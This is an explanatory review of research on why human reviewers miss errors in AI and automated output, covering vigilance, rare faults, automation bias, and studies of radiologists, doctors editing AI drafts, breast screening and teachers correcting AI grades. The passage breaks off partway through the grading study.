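# Bounded attention and human checking of machine-generated analysis

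## Why people miss errors: attention, effort and rare faults

Machine-generated analysis is any finding, figure, summary, program or argument that an automated system produces for a person to use, such as a draft diagnosis, a profit figure extracted from a company's accounts, or a list of suspected security holes. Because this output can be wrong, organisations usually ask someone to check it. When that person must review or approve the output before it takes effect, engineers and lawyers call them a human in the loop. This checker must accept, correct or reject the output.

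Human checking helps only if the checker notices mistakes. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since the 1940s, mostly with radar operators, radiologists, baggage screeners and pilots. Their experiments are still relevant, even though they predate today's AI systems, because they measured the limits of human checkers.

### Two minutes and twenty-four seconds

Bounded attention means that a person can examine only so much closely in a given time. Someone who has to check 200 machine-produced findings in an eight-hour day, working without a pause, has 2 minutes and 24 seconds for each. That is long enough to read a finding and judge whether it sounds right. Opening the source document, redoing the calculation or looking for something the machine left out will often take longer, and every extra minute spent on one finding leaves less time for the others.

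In a 1971 essay on organisations in an information-rich world, Herbert Simon argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in context in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon*, 2015). Simon added that somebody must decide where to direct this scarce attention, a point that matters more for a checker and that Jonaityte and Warglien quote at the start of their survey, *Attention and Organizations*. When a system produces 200 findings instead of 20, the checker has no more hours in which to read them.

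Simon also said that people cope by satisficing, which means they stop at the first option that seems good enough instead of searching for the best one. In a remark reproduced in MBA Depot's *Herbert Simon*, he said they can do this either by finding the optimum for a simplified version of the world or by finding a satisfactory answer for a more realistic one. A checker takes the first approach by confirming that every total adds up without asking whether the totals answer the client's question, and the second by reading for general plausibility.

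Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, points out in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that people generally know when something they are making is finished, or at least sufficient. But people checking for errors can't be sure there is anything to find, and have no description of it if there is, so they must decide when to stop without any signal from the work.

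### Looking without noticing

More time would not prevent every missed error, because people can look straight at something and fail to register it. Selective attention means processing some of what is in view at the expense of the rest. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested it on 24 radiologists in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013). The radiologists searched chest CT scans for lung nodules, small round growths that can be early cancers. The last case included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 (83%) did not report the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at its location.

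This result is easy to overinterpret, because the radiologists were looking for nodules and found far more of them than untrained volunteers, none of whom saw the gorilla either. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) hid a gorilla in a fingerprint during a matching task and found that professional analysts were more likely than novices to miss the large version. They interpreted this as a sign of expertise, since skilled analysts filter out details that are irrelevant to the match, as the gorilla was.

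Attention filters for what the checker has decided to look for, and a machine's mistakes may fall outside that. Someone looking for wrong numbers may miss a correct number attached to the wrong year. Omissions are even harder to catch because there is no wrong statement on the page to notice. Only a checker who already has an idea of what a complete answer contains will find the gap.

### Long watches

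Attention also changes during a session. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force found that trained and well-motivated radar observers on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay missed more and more of the blips that marked German submarines. It asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev describes the test Mackworth built in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*. A pointer moved the same distance round a blank white face every second, but skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes. The participant only had to report the skips.

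In Mackworth's 1948 results, people missed noticeably more skips after the first half hour and did not recover during the session. The National Academies chapter *Vigilance and Target Detection* puts the drop in detection at about 10 percent after 30 minutes, with a slower decline over the rest of two hours. Later laboratories found similar curves. *The vigilance decrement* (2025) reprints three of them. In one, the share of signals detected falls from near 85% to about 75%, and in the other two it falls from around 70% to slightly above 50%.

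A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call in the middle of the session, urging the participant to try harder, sharply improved it. Telling people beforehand to expect more signals in an upcoming danger zone had no effect.

Participants in the clock test could not pause the pointer, whereas someone checking findings can usually set the pace, go back and take breaks. A quota of 200 findings a day removes much of that freedom. *Vigilance and Target Detection* identifies the rate at which uneventful items go by as probably the strongest single influence on performance in this kind of task. When items go by faster, people catch fewer signals and their performance declines more steeply. It is therefore reasonable to expect the decline in fast, repetitive review, but the clock test is a weaker guide to how someone performs when they spend a morning on one long document.

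Psychologists have argued for sixty years about what actually declines. The argument needs two measures. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the checker identifies as wrong. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly rejects or changes. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no judgements, combines the two in order to separate a person's ability to tell good items from bad ones from that person's readiness to call an item bad. If H is the detection rate, F the false alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into its position on the normal curve, then

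d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures the ability, or sensitivity, and

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

measures the reluctance, or criterion. A high c means that the person wants strong evidence before reporting anything. Someone who becomes more reluctant will miss more errors and also raise fewer false alarms, with no loss of eyesight or skill.

Two of the first papers to apply these measures to long watches, both from 1963, reached different conclusions. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report a signal, while Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor found that sensitivity fell. *The vigilance decrement* traces the dispute to the present and seriously considers a third possibility, that people stop paying attention for parts of the session. This is hard to tell apart from the other two because a daydreaming person reports nothing, true or false, which looks like caution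 in the totals.

### Rare faults

The same measures also help with a second problem, which grows as machines improve. People miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search for tools among other everyday objects in cluttered images, a rough imitation of baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

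The low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, can be much larger for extremely rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on data from a game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden object. Players spotted 92% of the objects that appeared more than 1% of the time and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and describes it as resistant to most attempts to reduce it. One such attempt is to plant known targets, or seeded errors, among the real items.

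The best summary of the evidence is *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people's criterion moved by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "nothing there", a very large shift. Their sensitivity hardly changed, and the small difference could easily be chance. Rarity therefore makes people less willing to say they have seen a fault, but does not make the fault harder to see.

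Caruso and colleagues also give reasons to discount these figures somewhat. The shift was larger in experiments where participants learned after every image whether they had been right, because a long run of "correct, nothing there" showed them that targets were scarce. Few working checkers get such feedback, so laboratory results may overstate the shift in an office. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. In some sorting tasks without feedback, rarity has the reverse effect, and people who seldom see a bad item begin to broaden their idea of what counts as bad. A checker who rarely finds an error could in principle start to flag harmless oddities.

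Haste also explains part of the laboratory effect. Searchers who have got used to answering "no" press the button too soon, and can catch many of these slips if they are allowed to correct their last answer. Boredom explains another part. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, recorded how often their thoughts drifted, and attributed most of the missed rare targets to the drifting. This finding is more compatible with the meta-analysis than it may seem, since inattention and caution both produce a run of "no" answers. They call for different remedies, though, because a cautious checker needs a reason to report more doubts, while one whose mind has wandered needs a break or a different task.

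### Relying on the machine

In all these experiments, people had only the evidence to go on. Someone checking machine output also sees the machine's answer. Automation bias is the tendency to give that answer more weight than the evidence supports, and it produces two kinds of error. People make commission errors when they act on wrong advice from the machine without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. They make omission errors when they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

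Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a simulated flight experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this line of research, gives the details. Eighty students each flew eight simulated trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press the right button for each of 100 events, which occurred when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half the students worked from the instruments alone. The other half also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It was right on 88 events, gave no prompt on six, and gave a wrong instruction on six. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

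Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt (41%), while students without the aid missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the gauges in front of them contradicted the aid. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions.

Blind faith does not explain this well, because the students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. When asked afterwards how often it had alerted them when it should have, they estimated about 81%, but the true figure was 94%. Students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

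Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the professional pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

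Skitka tested some obvious remedies in a follow-up with 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did putting the word "Verify" on every instruction. Training people that they must verify did not reliably help. Explaining the two kinds of error in advance cut commission errors from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but did not reduce omission errors. People may remember the warning when they see a wrong instruction, but a missing prompt gives them no occasion to.

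The students did better with the aid than without it, getting 88.67 of the 100 events right compared with 83.68. The aid led to 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it was right, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The net effect was positive because the aid was right so often. With a less accurate aid, the students could have done worse than with none, and a person in the simulator would have had no easy way to tell.

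In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described the underlying difficulty in factories and power stations. She argued that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator. Designers give a task to a machine because the machine does it better, then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it properly. The operator is left with long, uneventful monitoring, which Mackworth had shown people do badly. Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up "effective visual attention" for long when they watch a source where very little happens (quoted in *Ironies of automation*, a 2020 blog post about her paper). An alarm can take over the monitoring, but someone then has to notice when the alarm is broken.

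Her second irony is that automation takes away the practice operators need to step in when something unusual goes wrong. Handling such faults takes more understanding than routine operation does, and people build that understanding by doing the work and seeing the results. A checker who has not written a financial analysis for five years has lost the same kind of practice.

### What gets through

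The number of errors that reach the person who relies on the result depends on both the detection rate and how many errors there were to begin with. Suppose that on one day 5% of the 200 findings are wrong and the checker detects 60% of the wrong ones. Later, a better system reduces the share of wrong findings to 1%, and the checker, who now seldom sees an error, detects only 30% of them.

| | Earlier system | Better system |
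|---|---|---|
| Wrong findings out of 200 | 10 | 2 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 6 | 0.6 |
| Errors that pass | 4 | 1.4 |
| False alarms, if sensitivity stays the same | about 8 | about 1 |

(The fractions are averages over many days. The detection rates are invented for the example, and the last row assumes a d′ of 2 in both cases.)

The results improve even though the checking gets worse. Whoever receives the findings now gets 1.4 errors instead of 4, and is right to prefer the second arrangement. But almost all of the improvement comes from the machine. The checker used to remove six errors a day and now removes about one every two days in the same hours of reading. The checker also raises almost no false alarms now, so a manager who counts only wrongful rejections may think the checker has become more accurate.

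The arrangement has also become fragile. Suppose a new type of document pushes the system's error rate back up to 5%. Until the checker notices and adjusts, a detection rate of 30% lets through seven of every ten errors, compared with four under the original arrangement. A drop in the number of errors that get past the checker is therefore poor evidence that human checking works.

### When a check is worth its cost

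If a day of checking catches half an error, it is fair to ask whether anyone should bother. Verification cost is the time and effort that it takes to find out whether an output is right. A check pays for itself when

(chance of error) × (detection rate) × (loss avoided) > cost of the check.

Suppose a missed error costs $1,000 and the checker's time costs $60 an hour. With the earlier system, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × $1,000, or $30 per finding. It takes 2 minutes and 24 seconds, which costs $2.40, so checking is plainly worthwhile. With the better system, the same check is worth $3, barely more than it costs. A careful ten-minute check that caught 90% of errors would be worth $9 and cost $10. A fuller version of the rule would also subtract the harm from false alarms, which further weakens the case for checking. Checking 200 findings for ten minutes each would take more than 33 hours,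 so in practice the cost of a careful check on one finding includes the value of the quick checks on others that it displaces.

This gives some support to people who skip checks. They seem to reason along these lines, at least loosely. Feigh cites research in which people weighed what they stood to gain and lose before deciding whether to verify an AI system's answer. From this point of view, a checker who accepts output from a very reliable system without checking it is using scarce attention sensibly, as Simon recommended, and the word "bias" is unfair. Skitka's students could make the same defence, because they had a joystick task that needed constant attention and relying on the aid raised their total score.

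People seldom know the quantities in the rule. An error that nobody catches usually leaves no record, so a checker who has found nothing wrong for a month cannot tell whether the system made no errors or the checker missed them. The detection rate is even harder to know, because measuring it requires a count of the missed errors, which somebody can get only by planting known errors or rechecking a sample. The students had both sources of information in front of them for over an hour, and still guessed that the aid failed to alert them about 19% of the time when the real figure was 6%. Under the rule, their own guess should have led them to look at the gauges more, but they looked less than the students who had no aid. The pilots who shut down an engine on a single message were likewise not following a policy that they were prepared to defend.

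The effort of checking also varies. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth uses the term "verification burden" for the mental work of evaluating an output that one did not create, from reasoning that one cannot inspect, when the system sounds as though it has already checked itself. This burden accumulates, so checks late in the day take more effort than the first and probably catch fewer errors. Hallsworth cites a survey of 1,488 workers in which those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12% more mental fatigue, though the survey cannot rule out that their jobs were more tiring to begin with. Finding an error adds to the burden because the checker then has to correct it and check again, and Feigh notes that people become less likely to fix a mistake the more work the repair requires.

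Hallsworth contrasts this burden with an opposite danger he calls vigilance atrophy, in which people become passive because nearly everything they check is fine and they approve nearly all of it. The same person can experience both in one day, and relieving one can make the other worse. An exhausted checker would benefit from fewer items and more structure, but a bored checker needs more to do.

The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. The checker bears the time and tedium of checking, but the loss from a missed error often falls on a patient, client or customer who never learns that a check was due. A checker who counts only their own effort and benefit can apply the rule correctly, skip the check, and leave someone else considerably worse off.

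## Doctors given wrong suggestions and flawed drafts

Some of the most direct measurements of human checking come from medicine. Researchers can take an image whose correct reading they already know, show it to doctors with a wrong suggestion, and count how often the doctors accept the suggestion.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. The radiologists gave each image a BI-RADS category, a standard numbered rating of how suspicious it looks. The researchers chose a suggested category for each image and presented it as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the 40 that followed, 12 were wrong.

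| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the novices, but they still chose the wrong category more than half the time. Novices were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was, a mistake that leads to unnecessary tests in a clinic.

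This is strong evidence of automation bias, but it doesn't show that the system made anyone less accurate overall. The researchers did not compare these results with the same radiologists reading without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging reported. The system was wrong 30% of the time, and at that rate the figures in the table give the novices an average score of about 62%. If they would have rated 60% of the images correctly on their own, the system barely helped them. With a system that was wrong 5% of the time, they would have scored about 77% if they had followed it just as readily.

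The simulation also limits how far the figures apply to hospitals. The researchers chose which images got a wrong suggestion and how wrong it was. A real system might fail mostly on images that radiologists also find difficult, or it might make mistakes that they spot at once. The simulated system was wrong on 12 of 40 images, which no hospital would knowingly accept, and this gave the radiologists many chances to become suspicious. They might be less alert with a system that was wrong once in 50 images, given how people behave when faults are rare.

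Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, found that radiologists tended to follow an AI's suggestions, right or wrong, whatever explanation came with them. In the experiment, 92 radiologists each read 15 mammogram examinations. The simulated AI suggested a category for each breast, and 8 of its 30 suggestions were wrong. Some radiologists could also open a heatmap, a coloured overlay of the areas that supposedly led to the suggestion, and some could see a list of contributing features such as tissue density. A video about the pitfalls of AI did not solve the problem either.

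One possible reason is that a heatmap for a wrong suggestion draws the doctor's attention to the wrong place. A senior radiologist drew the heatmaps in this experiment by hand, so a better explanation from a real system might still help.

### False alarms and missed findings

A smaller experiment with real software gave a more encouraging result for experts. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall that can burst. A commercial program had marked suspected aneurysms, and on ten of the scans at least one mark was a false alarm. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the marks and once without, a comparison that the mammogram experiment lacked.

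Where the program had raised a false alarm, the three least experienced radiologists said an aneurysm was "certainly not present" in 19 of 30 ratings without the program's marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The moderately experienced radiologists gave that rating 18 times without the marks and 14 times with them. The three most experienced, all specialists in brain imaging, gave it in 19 of 30 ratings both times.

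Three people are too few to show that specialists are immune. But there is a plausible reason why they did better than the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, where even very experienced readers did badly. A mark on an artery shows the reader exactly where to look, while a category for a whole mammogram doesn't point to any particular spot. Someone who has seen thousands of arteries can look at the marked spot and recognise a harmless loop in the vessel.

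The program also helped the same readers it misled. The least experienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms on their own and all of them with the program's marks. But the share of aneurysm-free patients they correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%, although with so few scans that drop could be chance. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the false alarms, compared with 9 when they read the same arteries unaided. Across all nine readers, the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds per scan.

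Some of the unnecessary follow-up came from concern about legal consequences. Two of the radiologists said this concern would make them feel compelled to follow up an AI finding they doubted. This complicates a remedy that Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which was to make users feel accountable for their own decisions. A doctor who fears blame for ignoring an alarm may respond to accountability by accepting more alarms.

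Kim and colleagues chose scans that tested false alarms, so their results are little help in judging what happens when the program fails to mark an aneurysm. Many of their readers assumed that the makers had tuned the program to miss very little, and didn't worry much about misses. A mammography experiment that used eye tracking suggests that they should have worried more. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the share of cancers that the typical reader found fell from 71% to 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The readers also looked at these cancers less often and for less time.

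Those eye movements show that the readers spent less time than usual looking at the cancer, so at least part of the loss came from where they directed their attention. If they had examined the cancer as closely as usual and still called it normal, the AI would have changed their judgement instead. A change in procedure might correct a failure of attention, for example by making people examine the evidence before they see the machine's answer.

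### Forming an opinion first

This idea is a type of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. They call their 48 participants physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

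The researchers had set the AI's answers themselves, and made them less accurate with each set of ten recordings. The AI was right on nine of the first ten, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a visual trace from a different recording, as a further clue that something had gone wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave their own answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

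The system could give only two possible answers, and it was wrong on all of the last ten recordings. Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline, and the other 30 did not.

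Writing down an opinion before seeing the AI's answer did not help. In the last ten recordings, participants who had done so averaged 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, the standard error of that gap is about 7 percentage points, so it is weak evidence that the procedure does harm.

The participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's answer, were about as accurate at the end of the session as at the beginning, so they were still hearing the heart sounds just as well. But after seeing the AI's answer, they changed some of their correct answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their first answers also fell during the session, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to blame themselves for the disagreements.

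Given what the participants had been told, this was quite reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only the AI is right in 0.96 × 0.20, or 19.2%, of cases, and only the doctor is right in 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore six times as likely as the doctor to be right, so the doctor should usually give way. The same calculation with the reliability levels in the experiment leads to a very different conclusion.

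| AI's true accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 | 86% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 69% |
| 60% | 4.4 | 27% |
| 50% | 5.0 | 20% |
| 0% | 8.0 | 0% |

(The 80% is an assumption for the example.)

The doctor needs to know which row applies, and can learn this from the number of disagreements but not from listening more carefully to one heart sound. Someone who wrote down every first answer could have counted the disagreements, but only in their head, and nobody told them which answers were correct. A running count on the screen might have helped more than another opinion. In a related proposal, Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor such systems centrally, because they can see shifts across many patients that a busy doctor cannot.

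Cognitive forcing had done better in an earlier, well-known experiment. In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested three versions on online volunteers who were making decisions about the nutritional content of meals. One version asked for the volunteer's own decision first, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and a third showed the answer only on request. People followed wrong AI suggestions less often with these designs than when they received a suggestion with an explanation, but they liked the more effective designs least.

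Several differences between the studies could explain the two results. Most people know something about food, so they can often find a reason to reject a bad suggestion if they think for a moment. A doctor who is unsure about a faint murmur can replay it but has no other facts to consult. Both groups in the heart-sound study also had to listen to the recording, so the comparison group was already doing much of the work that cognitive forcing is meant to prompt. The researchers had also given participants a specific, very high accuracy figure for the system, which then became less accurate. If these differences explain the results, cognitive forcing can help people who haven't thought about the question, but does much less for people who have but are unsure of their answer. Nobody has yet tested this by running the two tasks side by side.

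Schlicker and colleagues also ask what human oversight is supposed to achieve. The most ambitious goal is complementarity, where a person and a machine together do better than either alone. Their participants did not achieve it at any stage. While the AI was 90% accurate, people using it scored 81% and would have done better to copy it every time. Once the AI had deteriorated, they did better than it did but worse than people working without it.

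Doctors can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a randomized trial in which doctors worked through written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

### Draft replies to patients

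In the experiments on images and sounds, the machine gave a short answer to a question the doctor was also asked. Language models more often supply a finished text for the doctor to approve. Many American health systems use them to draft replies to patients' online portal messages, and a doctor is supposed to correct each draft before sending it.

In a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025), 20 practising primary care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-generated drafts, four of which contained errors. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the results. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the flawed drafts. Each flawed draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one doctor corrected all four.

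Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes errors in four drafts. One misspelled the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed the urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. Only five of the 20 doctors flagged that error. Depending on the draft, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed reply unedited.

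The errors in the two most dangerous drafts were omissions. Rest and fluids are good advice for a stomach virus, so a doctor who reads the draft for mistakes finds nothing to correct. To catch the omission, the doctor has to go back to the patient's message and ask what else could cause the symptoms, a question that a doctor writing without a draft has to ask anyway.

The simulation had no group that wrote its own replies, so we can't tell whether the doctors would have done better without the drafts. Tired doctors with a full inbox also miss warning signs when they write their own replies. Errors were fairly common, appearing in four of the 18 drafts, so the extreme rarity that makes baggage screeners careless can't explain the result. Without any feedback to the contrary, 90% of the doctors said after the exercise that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% said they were safe to use.

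In daily practice, doctors and nurses leave many drafts unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients. This figure doesn't show whether they rejected the right ones. Many drafts were unnecessary because the software produced one for every message, including the 80% that received no reply.

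The time it takes to check drafts may explain some of the reluctance. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care doctors, in which researchers compared AI drafts with real replies. They concluded that doctors may spend more time editing the drafts than writing replies themselves. If so, the quickest way for a doctor to benefit from a draft is to check it less.

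### Discharge papers

A discharge summary records what happened in hospital and what the patient should do next. Doctors who review a draft have usually just treated the patient, so they can check it against their own memory. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a randomized trial in a children's emergency department, which found that their memory helps with some errors much more than others.

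The trial compared 58 documents drafted by a language model with 59 that staff assembled from standard templates. The model added 22 statements that the child's record did not support, and the doctors removed 18 of them (82%). It also expanded 22 medical abbreviations wrongly, and the doctors caught 6 of those (27%).

An invented event stands out because it conflicts with what the doctor remembers. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it is a plausible medical phrase where the doctor expects one. The doctor knows what the abbreviation meant and can easily read that meaning into the text without noticing the actual words. A parent or another doctor who reads the document later does not have that knowledge.

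The doctors had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, which would look like diligent review to a manager who counted edits. Despite the errors that got through, the assessors rated no discrepancy in any of the 117 final records as seriously consequential. This is only partly reassuring, because even if about one in 20 AI-drafted records contained a serious error, a sample of 58 could still contain none. The families understood the two kinds of document equally well.

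*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a study of a different system, also found that doctors were good at removing invented details. One of the 50 drafts it audited described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors deleted this, and the sixth was the least experienced. Six drafts left something out, but so did 21 of the 36 notes that the same doctors had written by hand for those patients, which omitted the same item. Some omissions in a machine's draft are therefore details that most doctors would also have left out.

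Doctors can also find omissions when asked to look. In another hospital study, reported by TechTarget, doctors who reviewed AI-written discharge summaries flagged omissions in 25% of them, inaccuracies in 20% and invented content in 2%. They judged that 88% of the summaries had no potential for harm. These percentages count only the errors the doctors noticed, so we can't calculate a detection rate from them.

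Human review helped most with an older technology, speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech-recognition errors are often words that make no sense in their sentence, which a reader can notice without checking another source. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so their errors are harder to notice this way.

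### Sorting images for human readers

The strongest evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was a randomized trial with 105,934 women in the national screening programme. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard arm, while the other arm used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each one.

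Kristina Lång and colleagues described the procedure in the trial's first report, in 2023. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and, for examinations that scored 8 or more, marks on the suspicious areas.

Sánchez sets out the main results:

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
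|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are found between screening rounds, and they include cancers that the radiologists missed. In the AI arm, radiologists found 29% more cancers at screening with 44% fewer readings. This reduction is about what the procedure should produce. If two radiologists read a share *s* of examinations and one reads the rest, readings per woman fall from 2 to 1 + *s*. A 44% reduction makes *s* about 0.12, so about one examination in eight had a second reader.

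MASAI used AI mainly to decide how much human attention each case received, whereas in the experiments with wrong suggestions, the machine's answer affected what the doctor concluded. If the AI gave a cancer too low a score in MASAI, one radiologist read the images instead of two. Radiologists spent a disproportionate share of their time on the images most likely to show cancer. Putting a suggestion on every image doesn't reduce the number of images a reader has to get through.

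The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the sorting. The radiologists also saw scores and marks, which are a kind of suggestion and may have led them to cancers they would otherwise have overlooked. Suggestions can help when they point to something a doctor can inspect. Sánchez cites a randomized trial of 685 colonoscopy patients in which software marked possible growths on the live video. With the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

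Sorting has its own risk, because sending the most suspicious images to two readers leaves the single reader with a pile in which cancers are even rarer than usual. People miss the largest share of cancers when they are rare, and a low score on the screen could make this worse. If radiologists had become careless with the low-scoring images, more cancers should have appeared between screening rounds. The rate was instead 12% lower in the AI arm, although the margin of error runs from 35% lower to 18% higher.

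That uncertainty makes it harder to tell how much patients benefit. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers would probably have appeared in later years, and finding them early may save lives. Others might have grown too slowly to cause harm, so those women would have been treated unnecessarily. None of the trial's three main analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis.

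Researchers can discover mistakes in screening because a missed cancer usually grows until somebody notices it, and they can then count it against the trial arm in which it was missed. A patient who receives a reassuring reply about a stomach virus may also end up in hospital, but unless somebody connects the two events, the doctor who approved the draft will still believe it was safe.

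## Teachers correcting a wrong grade: source labels, warnings and pay

The doctors in these experiments knew that the suggestions came from a machine, so the results don't show whether they would have accepted the same mistakes from a colleague. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) made that comparison with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* They preregistered the experiment, publicly recording their plan in advance.

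Each teacher saw one student's work on an exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a list that marked each of five answers as correct or incorrect. They also saw a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which the survey randomly attributed to either a colleague or an AI grading system. The proposed mark was always wrong, and whether it was too low or too high was also random. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were correct, so the work deserved 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct, so it deserved 2. The teacher then entered their own mark.

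The outcome measure, which the researchers call the grading fairness gap, is the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one:

gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

The gap was 3 for a teacher who left the 5 in place and 0 for one who gave the fair mark.

| Proposed mark | Average gap, colleague's mark | Average gap, AI's mark | Estimated effect of the AI label (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
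| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

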